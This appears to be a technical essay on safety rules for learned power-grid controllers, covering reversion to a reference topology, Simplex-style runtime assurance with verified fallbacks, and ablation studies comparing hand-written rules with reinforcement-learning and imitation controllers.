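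Reversion made almost no difference to how controllers trained without an opponent performed under attack. They survived between 4.59% and 4.97% of steps in all 16 combinations. When run without the rule, two of the three sets trained with it did slightly better than the baseline.

### Is the reference really the most stable configuration?

A controller that never acts leaves every substation in the reference configuration all the time. On the 14-substation grid, this controller failed in every episode, even without an opponent. The reference topology may therefore be a good state to be in when the next problem arises, but staying in it does not solve every problem that arises in a month.

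Adding the rule to already trained PPO controllers did not help, so returning to the reference state does not make the grid safer with every controller. On the 36-substation grid, however, Lehna and colleagues measured a gain when they added reversion to a greedy controller, which needs no training. The value of the rule evidently depends on the grid and on what the controller does between returns.

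The 2024 study tested whether other configurations could also be good targets. The researchers ran a greedy controller through many scenarios on the 118-substation grid, counted how long it stayed in each topology without acting, and kept the 500 most frequent as targets. When the highest loading is between 0.85 and 0.95, the new program works out which substation changes lead to each target and simulates their combined effect. It picks a target with a predicted loading below 0.85 and makes the changes one substation at a time. Above 0.95, the learned controller acts on single substations, and below 0.80, the usual reversion rule applies.

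Over 20 random seeds and 52 week-long scenarios, the program with target topologies scored 41.26 on the competition scale, compared with 37.13 for the same controller without them. Median survival rose from 988 to 1,232 steps (3.4 to 4.3 days). A version that only lowered the learned controller's activation threshold to 0.85 scored 33.07, so acting earlier does not explain the gain. All these controllers included reversion, so the target topologies added a benefit beyond that of returning to the reference state.

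Most of the program's 50 most-used targets differ from the reference at only one or two substations, though the second most used differs at four. *HUGO* attributes their robustness to this closeness. But the search method may account for part of the pattern. The greedy controller starts every scenario in the reference topology and reverts substations when loading is low, so it spends more time near the reference than a controller without that rule would. A stable configuration that differs at six substations could easily be missing from the list because the search never reached it.

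### When a return does harm

A return can undo a repair that the grid still needs. In the example with lines A and B, suppose the revert threshold is 0.80 and the predicted loading after a return must be below 0.90. At 80 megawatts, the split keeps A's loading at 0.74. The simulator predicts 0.86 after a return, so the rule layer reverses the split. Consumption then rises to 90 megawatts and A reaches 0.97, which activates the learned controller to split the substation again. If consumption keeps moving between 80 and 90 megawatts, the rule layer will reverse the split at each low and the controller will restore it at each high.

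The gap between the thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95 is too small to prevent this, because the return itself raises the loading by most of that amount, from 0.74 to 0.86. After a return at just under 84 megawatts, a rise of less than 5 megawatts is enough to trigger another split. If the loading predicted after the return had to be below 0.80, the return would wait until consumption fell to about 74 megawatts, and consumption would then have to rise by 14 megawatts to trigger another split. A minimum interval between returns also slows the cycle, and a forecast covering the next few hours could avoid it altogether.

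The cycle is worse without a simulation. With a revert threshold of 0.90 and steady consumption of 90 megawatts, the split lowers A to 0.83, the rule immediately reverses the split, and A returns to 0.97. The substation would switch every five minutes unless a cool-down period prevented it.

Something like this may have happened in the July week when Lehna and colleagues' improved greedy controller kept changing the topology. That controller had a reversion rule, while the original greedy controller, which they do not describe as unstable, had none. But reversion cannot have been the only cause, because the learned controller used the same rule that week and stayed within two substations of the reference on the day the switching began, while the greedy controllers moved three away.

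The reference can also become unsafe when a line is out of service. It specifies the busbar for each element, but engineers usually judge its robustness with all lines in service. Suppose a third line, C, normally helps supply the town. When the town consumes 100 megawatts and the substation is on a single busbar, A's loading is 0.77 with C in service and 1.08 with C out for maintenance. If a rule layer returns the substation to the reference during the night, a five-minute simulation shows no overload, because A's loading is then only 0.43. The overload appears many hours later, at the morning peak.

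Grid2Op supplies the start and duration of each line's next planned maintenance, so a rule layer could check whether returning to the reference topology would be safe for the whole outage. Engineers could also prepare a different reference topology for the outage of each important line. *HUGO* suggests that target topologies would be useful when the base topology is unavailable, for example after a line disconnection, but its experiments do not measure that case separately.

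The published results offer little evidence on how often these failures occur. The 14-substation grid in the van der Sar study has no planned maintenance. The 36-substation grid has maintenance and an opponent, and reversion raised the average score there, but it could still have caused the failure in some scenarios.

### Calm conditions and emergencies

Reversion is a poor emergency action because the existing splits may be all that keeps the lines within their limits. Returning the example substation at 100 megawatts would raise A from 0.92 to 1.08 and create the overload that the split was meant to relieve. When the grid is calm, the rule layer can reject a doubtful return and try again later with little harm.

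A full return may also take too long. It needs 25 minutes from depth 5, and an overloaded line can trip well before then. A cool-down period on a recently changed substation would delay it further. The grid could also be overloaded in an intermediate configuration, such as depth 3, even if it is safe at depths 5 and 0. An emergency fallback, which takes over when the learned controller's action is unacceptable, can use the reference topology only if the whole sequence of changes stays within limits, starting from the grid's state at that moment.

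## What a fallback rule can guarantee

A fallback controller is useful only if it takes over while the system can still be saved. For example, an emergency return to a power grid's reference topology comes too late if a line trips halfway through the switching sequence. The rule layer therefore needs to verify, before each action the learned controller takes, that the fallback could still recover the system from the resulting state.

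The Simplex architecture pairs a learned controller with a simpler fallback controller. Engineers have proved that the fallback keeps the system within its limits when it takes over from a known set of states. The learned controller proposes each action, and a decision module checks the proposal and lets one of the two controllers act. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers can therefore change the learned controller without repeating the verification.

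Hobbs and colleagues open with a case in which the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that it was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

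### Admissible and recoverable states

A state is admissible if it satisfies every limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep every later state admissible. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no braking can prevent the crash.

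Write A for the set of admissible states and R for the set of recoverable ones. R lies inside A and is usually smaller. If x is the present state, u the learned controller's proposal, b(x) the fallback's action and w a disturbance such as a change in demand, the next state is f(x, u, w). The switching rule is:

- execute u if f(x, u, w) is in R for every possible disturbance w;
- otherwise, execute b(x).

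The decision module tests whether the next state is recoverable, which is stricter than testing whether it is admissible. If the system could break a limit between two checks and be back within it by the second, the rule must also cover the time between checks.

The safety theorem follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the learned controller's action passes the check, the next state is recoverable. If it fails the check, the fallback acts instead, and the next state is recoverable by the definition of R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never leaves R and never breaks a limit, whatever the learned controller proposes.

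### A water tank

A tank may hold at most 10 metres of water. The level can rise by 0.3 metres per minute, and the controller acts once a minute. The fallback is a pump that needs four minutes to start, after which the level stops rising.

A one-step check accepts an action if the level will be at most 10 metres a minute later, so it lets the learned controller act at levels up to 9.7 metres. Suppose the level is 9.7 metres and rises to 10.0 over the next minute. The check now predicts 10.3 and triggers the pump, but the water rises for another four minutes to 11.2 metres and the tank overflows, even though every one-step prediction was correct.

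A recoverability check starts from the pump's delay. The level can rise by 1.2 metres while the pump starts, so the highest recoverable level is 8.8 metres. The learned controller may act for one more minute only if the level will still be recoverable afterwards, so the decision module must switch above 8.5 metres. In the worst case, the level rises from 8.5 to 8.8 metres during the learned controller's last minute, then to exactly 10.0 metres before the pump takes effect.

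This guarantee has no slack, so it fails as soon as one of its assumptions does:

| Assumption | Example of a breach | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The inflow raises the level by 0.4 m per minute | 10.5 m |
| Bounded disturbances | A storm adds 0.2 m per minute | 11.0 m |
| Working sensors | The gauge reads 0.3 m too low | 10.3 m |
| Fallback acts in time | The pump needs six minutes to start | 10.6 m |
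| Recoverable start | The level is already 9.2 m at the start | 10.4 m |

The decision module must also run correctly and on time. Engineers can allow for known uncertainty in the calculation. If they assume a rise of up to 0.5 metres per minute to cover the storm, the highest recoverable level falls to 8.0 metres and the decision module must switch at 7.5 metres. This wider guarantee reduces the learned controller's operating range by another metre.

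### Finding the recoverable set

In the tank, the recoverable set can be found with one subtraction. Most systems have several interacting variables, and engineers define the set in one of two ways. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) calls these explicit and implicit. An explicit definition is a formula that engineers derive in advance, so checking a state during operation takes little time. With an implicit definition, the system must simulate the fallback from the predicted state at every step, and the state counts as safe if the simulated path never breaks a limit.

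One way to show that a state is recoverable is to use a barrier certificate, a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall from positive to negative while the fallback is in control. If h is positive, the fallback can therefore keep the system safe. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a microgrid, a small power system that combines local sources, such as solar panels and batteries, with local consumers and can run without the main grid. The learned controller is a neural network that regulates voltage. The fallback is a droop controller, a standard method that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power.

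The decision module estimates the value of h at the next step, ĥ(x, u), and subtracts an upper bound λ(u) on the estimation error. It switches to the fallback if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0,

or if the state is so close to an operating limit that it could cross it within one step. Damare and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the modelled system safe. They report that it also did so in a detailed power system simulator when an attacker manipulated the neural network, without switching too cautiously. The experiments cover microgrids with up to three energy sources, and the guarantee concerns their voltages. Line overloads on a transmission grid are a different problem.

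### Black-Box Simplex

Proving in advance that a fallback is safe can be harder than building one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their fallback may be a neural network and may even be wrong, because the decision module checks its plans during operation:

```
1. The learned controller proposes a command.
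2. The fallback adds further commands that should bring the
   system to a state where it can stay safe forever.
3. The decision module predicts the result of the whole sequence.
4. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the stored sequence.
   If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the old one stays.
5. The system executes the first command of the stored sequence
   and removes it from the list.
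```

In the tank example, the sequence might be "continue for one minute, then start the pump and keep it running". At 8.3 metres the predicted peak is 9.8, so the decision module stores the sequence and the learned controller acts. If the level rises to 8.6 and the controller proposes to continue, the predicted peak under the new sequence is 10.1. The decision module rejects the new sequence and executes the rest of the stored one, which starts the pump immediately and keeps the peak at 9.8 metres.

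Safety depends on three conditions: the system starts with a safe sequence, the model covers every possible disturbance, and the decision module accepts only sequences that are permanently safe. When the system reaches the last command in a sequence, it repeats that command indefinitely, so the final state must be one where this is harmless, such as a drone on the ground or a car stopped at the roadside.

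Mehmood and colleagues tested the method in simulations of robots and aircraft. In one run, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed commands ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The aircraft simulation used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. The researchers applied them to groups of F-16s flying towards a common centre. The decision module had to maintain a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision. The table gives the smallest separation in each scenario.

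| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the neural networks were safe by themselves but forced long detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass much closer to each other, so they deviated less from their intended routes.

Computation time limits the method. The model simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. Between commands, a single processor could therefore predict about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft but only about 7 seconds for a group of 15, though parallel processors would help. If a result is late, the aircraft can still follow the stored sequence, so the delay does not endanger it, but it does take control away from the learned controller.

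### Handing control back

After the fallback takes over, the decision module determines when the learned controller may resume. In these designs, the timing affects how often control switches back and forth but not the safety proof, because every later proposal must pass the same check.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses a larger margin for returning control than for taking it over. If the recoverable set can shrink by at most λ in one step, the fallback takes over when h < λ and returns control when h > mλ, where m is a number of steps greater than 1. For the tank, h is the distance below 8.8 metres and λ is 0.3 metres. With m = 5, the learned controller resumes only when the level falls below 7.3 metres, and then keeps control for at least five minutes.

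A two-second microgrid simulation shows why the return to the main controller matters. All voltages stayed within their limits, but each switch between controllers made the voltage jump suddenly. The main controller was a simple rule, so the test doesn't show how a neural network would perform in that role.

A fixed waiting time is another option. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, designed a controller for a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned path. Control returns to the learned controller when

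predicted next state is in R, and t ≥ t_s + T_d,

where t_s is the time of the takeover and T_d is the dwell time, the period the fallback needs to settle the system. The robot may remain under the fallback longer than necessary, because T_d has to cover slow recoveries as well as quick ones.

### Several fallbacks and a real robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design with two fallbacks. Instead of waiting a fixed time, it returns control to the learned controller as soon as the robot enters an inner region where its path error has been proved to shrink. One fallback drives slowly and can recover from larger errors, while the other is faster but can recover from a smaller set of states. The learned controller may continue as long as either fallback could recover,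 and the decision module can switch from the slow fallback to the fast one during a recovery.

In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per design. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. With both fallbacks available, the decision module intervened at an average error of 0.439 metres, compared with 0.406 for the slow fallback alone and 0.392 for the fast one. Using both therefore allowed the main controller about 8% more error before intervention, on average, than using the slow fallback alone.

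These simulations looked one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead, which is enough if the model is exact. It was not enough on the physical robot, where the same one-step rule allowed errors of 5.4 to 11.4 metres. The proof had left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the robot responds to a command. The researchers then made the decision module predict further ahead:

| Prediction | Takeovers | Breaches of the 1 m limit |
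|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 |

The longer prediction makes the fallback intervene earlier, which leaves a margin for physics the model omits. But the researchers chose its length by experiment, so the mathematical guarantee no longer covers the whole system. Seventy takeovers without a breach are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip and delays to the model, which would give the larger margin a formal basis.

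### Why the grid rules are heuristics

None of the grid rules described so far rests on a proven recoverable set. Each checks something related to safety and leaves part of the argument open:

| Rule | What it checks | What a proof would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold | The highest line loading | A link between loading and recoverability |
| One-step simulation | Loading just after an action | A safe continuation from that state |
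| N-1 check | Loading just after the loss of a listed line | A remedy for any overload that follows |
| Tree search | Up to 200 steps of one simulated future | Coverage of other demand, weather and outages |
| Reversion | Loading after a return to the reference | Proof that the reference remains safe |

Tree search comes closest to Black-Box Simplex, because it looks for a whole sequence of actions that keeps the grid running. It would need to test that sequence against every disturbance within stated bounds and keep the last safe sequence in reserve. The sequence would also need to end in a state that stays safe, which is difficult because a grid, unlike a car, cannot simply stop. Returning to the reference topology and waiting is not permanently safe, as the failures of the controller that never acts showed. It would be easier to guarantee safety for a limited time, such as the two hours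 before more operators can arrive.

What a fallback can guarantee also depends on what counts as a failure. On a real grid, operators can cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. If the definition of an admissible state permits this, many more states are recoverable. Grid2Op's definition does not, so a fallback that cut off customers would fail automatically.

Some recent work on learned grid control describes a weaker check in the language of guarantees. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that enforces safety as a "runtime invariant". The shield simulates one step and rejects an action if any line would be loaded above its limit. It then searches a short list for a replacement that keeps every line within its limit and changes the proposed action as little as possible. The paper does not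 prove that the accepted state is recoverable. The formula for choosing a replacement also has no solution when every available action leaves a line overloaded, which can easily happen after an outage.

Malik's results fit this reading. On the 14-substation grid, over 30 episodes of at most 200 steps, the learned controller survived an average of 164.3 steps without the shield and 187.6 with it. A third controller, "Random Safe", averaged 102.1. Its name suggests that it chose random actions behind the same shield. If so, it should have survived all 200 steps if the shield guaranteed safety. In 20 further episodes with a forced line outage, the unshielded controller failed within 50 steps on average, while the complete design, which adds a higher-level learned policy, consistently reached the end. These results are encouraging, but the episodes were short.

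### Why proofs are hard on a transmission grid

The methods that work for microgrid voltage assume that the system changes smoothly. A barrier certificate limits how fast h can fall, but a bus split or a line trip changes the power flows instantly. Engineers would need a condition for each topology and for each possible jump between topologies. Checking the 14-substation grid's 23 million topologies once, at one second each, would take about nine months, and each topology would have to be safe for a range of production and consumption.

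Cascades add sharp thresholds, such as the 150% loading at which Grid2Op disconnects a line immediately. If the forecast is too uncertain to determine whether a line will cross this threshold, a proof has to cover both cases. Ten such lines could produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each disconnection changes the flows that determine which lines disconnect next.

In the earlier example of two identical parallel lines, if each is loaded at 0.76, the loss of one raises the loading on the other to 1.52, and that line trips before any controller can act. The system can therefore recover from the loss of either line only if each is loaded at 0.75 or less. Even then, the fallback needs a remedy that works within ten minutes.

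The other obstacle is the size of the system. Jäger and colleagues' robot model has only two state variables, the distance from the path and the heading error, yet verifying one fallback setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop. Mehmood and colleagues handled 240 variables in the simulation with 15 aircraft, but their decision module predicted individual flight paths from an exact model. Predicting every possible path under uncertainty takes far more computation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, presents Simplex as a practical complement to testing because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still infeasible.

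The distributed microgrid design from 2020 may offer one way to reduce the problem. Each power source has its own decision module and a certificate with only three variables: phase angle, frequency and voltage. If every local guarantee holds, the guarantee for the whole microgrid holds too. Voltage limits suit this approach because each applies at a single point. Line overloads are harder to divide, since a switch in one region can shift power to lines far away.

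### Does the fallback leave the learned controller anything to do?

The main objection to Simplex is that a cautious fallback may take over so often that the learned controller adds little. The safety theorem does not rule this out, because a design that always used the fallback would also satisfy it. The decision module switches to the fallback earlier than necessary because the proof has to cover the worst case and because methods for calculating the recoverable set usually find only part of it.

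Published tests show that takeovers can be rare. In Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues' simulation of 15 robots moving as a flock, the fallback was in control 2.47% of the time. Without it, the same flock broke the separation limit several times. On a real urban test track, Jäger and colleagues' design supervised a neural network trained on human driving. Excluding activations at the start and end, as the researchers did, the fallback took over about once per run over three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds.

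However, the share of time a fallback is active can be misleading for a grid. A learned controller with an activation threshold makes so few decisions that a fallback active for 1% of the day could replace nearly all of them. The share of the controller's decisions that the fallback overrides would be a better measure.

Engineers can also enlarge the recoverable set by making the fallback act sooner. If the tank's pump started in two minutes instead of four, the learned controller could act up to 9.1 metres instead of 8.5. The decision module can also check the actual proposal instead of assuming the worst one. At 8.7 metres, it could then still accept an action that raises the level by no more than 0.1 metres. Several fallbacks with different strengths extend the set further, though the gain in the robot experiment was small.

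Another approach is to teach the learned controller to stay away from the boundary. In Damare and colleagues' microgrid design, the neural network keeps training while the fallback is in control. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) calls this line of work Neural Simplex and describes it as a way to reduce unnecessary takeovers by passing limited information from the safe controller to the learned one.

Black-Box Simplex proves that the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence. Real software can only approximate the last two conditions, so some unnecessary takeovers will remain.

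How much a guarantee restricts the learned controller depends on where the system has to operate. If the tank normally stays between 4 and 7 metres, a takeover at 8.5 metres hardly matters. A congested grid leaves less room for this. Guaranteeing against the loss of either of the two parallel lines would require the fallback to act above a loading of 0.75. The learned controller in the van der Sar baseline stays inactive until 0.95, so the fallback would already be in control before the learned controller made its first decision.

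## What the rules and the learned controller each contribute

A learned controller on a transmission grid acts only occasionally, when hand-written rules allow it to. The rules often also screen its proposals and later undo its changes. When such a system keeps a simulated grid running for a month, the rules may account for much of its success.

### The comparison that would settle it

To find out how much each part contributes, researchers would need to run four versions of the same system on the same scenarios. The results here are invented:

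| Version | Symbol | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | S₀ | 20% |
| Learned controller alone | S_L | 50% |
| Rules alone | S_R | 60% |
| Both | S_LR | 70% |

In this example, the learned controller adds S_L − S₀ = 30 points on a grid without rules, but only S_LR − S_R = 10 points on a grid with them. The gains differ because the controller and the rules prevent some of the same failures. An engineer who will install the rules anyway needs the second figure.

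Without a controller, an activation threshold and a reversion rule do nothing on a grid that starts in its reference topology. A useful rules-only system therefore needs some way to choose an action in an emergency, and most researchers use a greedy agent. Another option is to propose random actions and filter them with a simulation check. Malik's "Random Safe" controller appears to work this way, and it failed sooner than the learned controller running without the check. If it does work this way, learning contributed more than the check did in those short episodes.

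Four larger studies each cover part of the comparison. Three of them are the work of Lehna and colleagues, Marchesini and colleagues and van der Sar and colleagues. The other is by Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, who trained networks to imitate a greedy agent. The table gives one result from each study for every version it tested:

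| Study | Measure | Neither | Learned alone | Rules alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehna and colleagues, 36 substations | Competition score | 0 | not tested | 48.90 | 49.12 |
| Hassouna and colleagues, 118 substations | Competition score | 0 | not tested | 37.91 | 43.84 |
| Marchesini and colleagues, 14 substations | Steps survived | not reported | 74% | not tested | 99% |
| van der Sar and colleagues, 14 substations | Steps survived | 20.90% | not tested | 100% | 96.85% |

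Every row of the table is missing at least one entry. Three studies show what a learned controller adds to hand-written rules, but only the study by Marchesini and colleagues shows the effect of adding rules to a learned controller.

### Greedy and learned control on the 36-substation grid

Lehna and colleagues asked whether a sufficiently good rule-based controller could match a learned one. They started from the entry that placed second in the 2020 robustness track. It contains a greedy controller and a network that first imitates that controller and then improves by reinforcement learning. In the competition, the learned version had scored almost eight points more than the greedy one. The researchers then added an N-1 search and a reversion rule to both controllers.

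They ran each controller on the competition's 24 test scenarios with 30 random seeds because they had noticed that the seed strongly affected the score.

| Controller | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 0 |
| Older expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 |
| Original greedy controller | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| Greedy, with N-1 actions | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| Greedy, with N-1 actions and reversion | 48.90 | 4.67 |
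| Learned, with N-1 actions and reversion | 49.12 | 4.08 |

Adding N-1 actions and reversion raised the greedy controller's score by 10.46 points, or 27%. The N-1 actions account for 3.44 points and reversion for the other 7.02. Both gains are statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p < 0.0001, respectively). The researchers tested reversion only on top of the N-1 actions, so its effect on the original controller is unknown. The N-1 step also lengthened the list of actions from 208 to 508, so some of its gain may come from having more choices. A test with 300 extra actions from an ordinary search would show how much.

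The learned controller scored 0.22 points more than the best greedy controller, with a p-value of 0.85. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.0 to 2.5 points for the difference. A large advantage for either controller is therefore unlikely on these scenarios, but a small one is possible.

The two controllers scored similarly but behaved differently. In the run that Lehna and colleagues examined closely, both acted mostly at the same three major substations, but the greedy controller diverted power from the busiest one towards the south-east and north-west, while the learned controller diverted it towards the north-east. The researchers suggest that the two could offer operators alternative remedies, and they consider the learned controller's speed its clearest advantage.

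The paper concludes that reconnecting lines and simulating actions before execution account for a large part of the learned controller's score. This is plausible, but the experiment does not measure it because the network was never run without these rules. The network also learned its first policy from a greedy controller and chooses from the same 508 actions, so it is less surprising that the two score similarly than it would be if they had been designed independently.

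### When a learned ranking beats the greedy agent

The comparison by Hassouna and colleagues better isolates the effect of learning. Their greedy agent and the networks that imitate it choose from the same 2,030 actions on the 118-substation grid. All become active at a loading of 0.90, reconnect lines automatically, and revert to the reference topology when simulation predicts a loading of 0.80 or lower.

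The researchers trained the networks in two ways. With hard labels, a network learns only which action the greedy agent chose. With soft labels, it also learns how good the other actions were. Each action a receives a weight

Ψ(a) = exp(e_a/τ) / Σ_b exp(e_b/τ), with e_a = 1 − ρ̂_max(a) and τ = 0.01,

where ρ̂_max(a) is the highest line loading that the simulator predicts after the action. Suppose three actions lead to predicted loadings of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.90. A hard label gives the first action a weight of 100%. The soft labels are about 73%, 27% and practically zero, so the network learns that the second action would also have worked.

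The researchers tested each controller on 52 week-long scenarios with 20 seeds. In the table below, a graph network is a neural network whose structure follows the grid's connections.

| Controller | Mean score | Median steps survived (of 2,016) |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 229 |
| Greedy agent | 37.91 | 1,014 |
| Ordinary network, hard labels | 37.54 | 1,020 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.28 | 1,048 |
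| Ordinary network, soft labels | 40.73 | 1,113 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.84 | 1,293 |
| Graph network, soft labels and N-1 check | 44.43 | 1,299 |

The networks trained on hard labels merely matched the greedy agent. With the same rules in place, soft labels added 3.19 points for the ordinary network and 5.56 for the graph network. Learning therefore improved the results here beyond what the rules and the simulator achieved by themselves.

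The controllers choose actions differently, which complicates this. The greedy agent takes the action with the lowest predicted loading, whereas the program around each network goes down the network's ranking and takes the first action that brings the loading below 0.90, or does nothing if no action does. This looser method might be better in itself, but the networks with hard labels also use it and gained almost nothing.

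Hassouna and colleagues think the greedy agent often chooses an action that is slightly better at the time but leaves the grid in a poor topology for later. A network trained with soft labels learns from comparisons of many acceptable actions across many situations, so it tends to choose those that often work. The experiment supports the benefit of soft labels but does not directly test this explanation.

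The greedy agent could also have been stronger. It did no N-1 check, and Lehna and colleagues had gained 3.44 points by giving their greedy controller N-1 actions on the smaller grid. It is unclear how much of the gap between the greedy agent and the best network would remain with a similar addition here. Adding a live N-1 check to the graph network raised its average score by only 0.59 points, well within the range of chance, and slightly lowered its median score.

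### Learned controllers without any rules

Marchesini and colleagues tested learned controllers that had to choose an action at every time step, with no rule to keep them idle. They trained the controllers with PPO and two other algorithms, DQN and SAC. DQN estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate, while SAC rewards variety in the actions to encourage exploration.

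The researchers then added hand-written rules in two versions. The idle rule keeps the controller inactive while loading is below 0.95. The recovery rule does the same but also uses these periods to return substations to their original configuration, starting with the one that differs most. As the researchers describe them, neither rule simulates an action first.

Each cell gives the share of a month-long episode survived with no rules, with the idle rule and with the recovery rule, in that order.

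| Grid | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 7% / 86% / 74% | 74% / 99% / 97% | 17% / 56% / 16% |
| 36, with opponent | 4% / 14% / 19% | 6% / 17% / 29% | 1% / 10% / 13% |
| 118, no opponent | 6% / 17% / 18% | 7% / 13% / 18% | 15% / 18% / 19% |
| 118, with opponent and batteries | 7% / 19% / 27% | 4% / 18% / 28% | 1% / 15% / 19% |

The rules improved survival in 23 of the 24 comparisons, even though the versions with rules completed far fewer training steps within the 48-hour limit because checking and computing reversions took time.

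A rule for doing nothing can help a lot by giving the controller fewer chances to make a serious mistake. A month has about 8,000 steps, so a controller that acts at each one has 8,000 such chances. If one action in a thousand were fatal, that controller would have about a 0.03% chance (0.999^8,000) of surviving the month, while one that acted only 20 times would have a 98% chance. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from stopping the controller from doing damage. Without rules, the DQN controller survived 7% of the month on the 14-substation grid, less than the 20.90% that a passive controller survived in the van der Sar study, although the conditions differed.

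Marchesini and colleagues observe that idling worked better than reverting, the recovery rule, on the smallest grid, which has 14 substations. But in their table, reverting did better in all nine comparisons on the larger grids, including one with 118 substations. This may be because old splits do more harm when maintenance and line attacks keep changing the grid.

The study did not test the rules without a controller. Both rules would leave the grid alone in that case, so the test would only show how a passive grid performs. A greedy agent behind the same rules would be a more informative control. The controllers "without rules" also had some help from engineers. The researchers ran 72 hours of simulation, ranked all the actions by how long the grid survived after each, and selected the 50 actions these controllers could choose from.

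The researchers also tried to make the controller learn safe behaviour by itself. They gave PPO limits on certain costs and trained it to maximise

J − Σ_i λ_i (C_i − τ_i),

where J is the expected reward, C_i is the expected cost of type i and τ_i is its limit. The penalty weight λ_i grows while the cost exceeds the limit. One version allowed no unserved demand and no electrical islands, and another set a budget for line overloads.

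The constrained controllers ran even the 14-substation grid poorly, with worse overloads than ordinary PPO. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made training too difficult. They tried only one constrained algorithm, so a better one might succeed. In these tests, though, a one-line idle rule helped the grid far more than penalties meant to teach caution.

### Combining the best settings

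Van der Sar and colleagues combined the options that had performed best in their separate experiments into one controller. Three of these options concern rules: a higher activation threshold, early disconnection of overloaded lines, and reversion. The others concern training: the network receives only the line loadings as measurements, the reward includes a bonus for completing an episode and a penalty for failure, and line limits take effect gradually during training.

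Without an opponent, the baseline completed 78.6% of episodes and the combined controller 94.0%. The table shows the results of adding each change alone to the baseline and of removing it from the combined controller.

| Change | Baseline plus this change | Combined controller without it |
|---|---|---|
| Line loadings only | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Bonus and penalty | 81.0% | 92.6% |
| Gradual line limits | 81.6% | 97.2% |
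| Activation threshold of 0.99, not 0.95 | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Early disconnection | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Reversion | 88.8% | 91.2% |

Removing four of the six changes improved the result. Only reversion and the new reward seemed to help the combined controller, and their effects of 2.8 and 1.4 points could be noise. Giving the network fewer measurements, without changing the rules, raised completion to 92.8%. This gain was almost as large as the combined controller's, and a comparison that varied only the rules would have missed it.

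The greedy agent still did better, completing every episode. On a grid this small, simulating every action is practical, so learning adds little except speed.

Under attack, the combined controller uses a different set of changes, including a list of just nine robust configurations. It survived 8.65% of steps, or about 58 hours of a 28-day episode, while a baseline trained for equally long survived 6.02%, or about 40 hours. Removing any one of the changes shortened survival, so there is better evidence here that they work together. But no controller completed an episode, and the greedy agent survived longer than the combined controller, at 9.03%.

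Even that comparison favors the learned controller, because the 9.03% comes from a greedy agent with 133 actions. With the same nine configurations as the combined controller, the greedy agent survived 9.94%, about nine hours longer than the learned controller. It needed only 31 milliseconds per decision, so speed is a weak reason to use learning here.

### Why the separate gains do not add up

The six changes in the table gained 46.6 percentage points in total when tested separately. Adding that to the baseline would give a completion rate of 125%, which is impossible. A fairer prediction assumes that each change removes its own fraction of the remaining failures, independently of the others. The line-loading change, for instance, cut failures from 21.4% to 7.2%, or to about a third. Multiplying all six fractions gives

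21.4% × 0.34 × 0.89 × 0.86 × 0.35 × 0.87 × 0.52 ≈ 0.9%.

The combined controller actually failed in 6.0% of episodes, almost seven times as many, so the changes are not independent.

Two safety rules can prevent the same failures. Suppose 21 of 100 episodes fail, and one rule would prevent 14 of those failures and another would prevent 10. If the second rule's 10 are all among the first rule's 14, adding it to the first prevents no more failures, even though both rules would look valuable in separate experiments.

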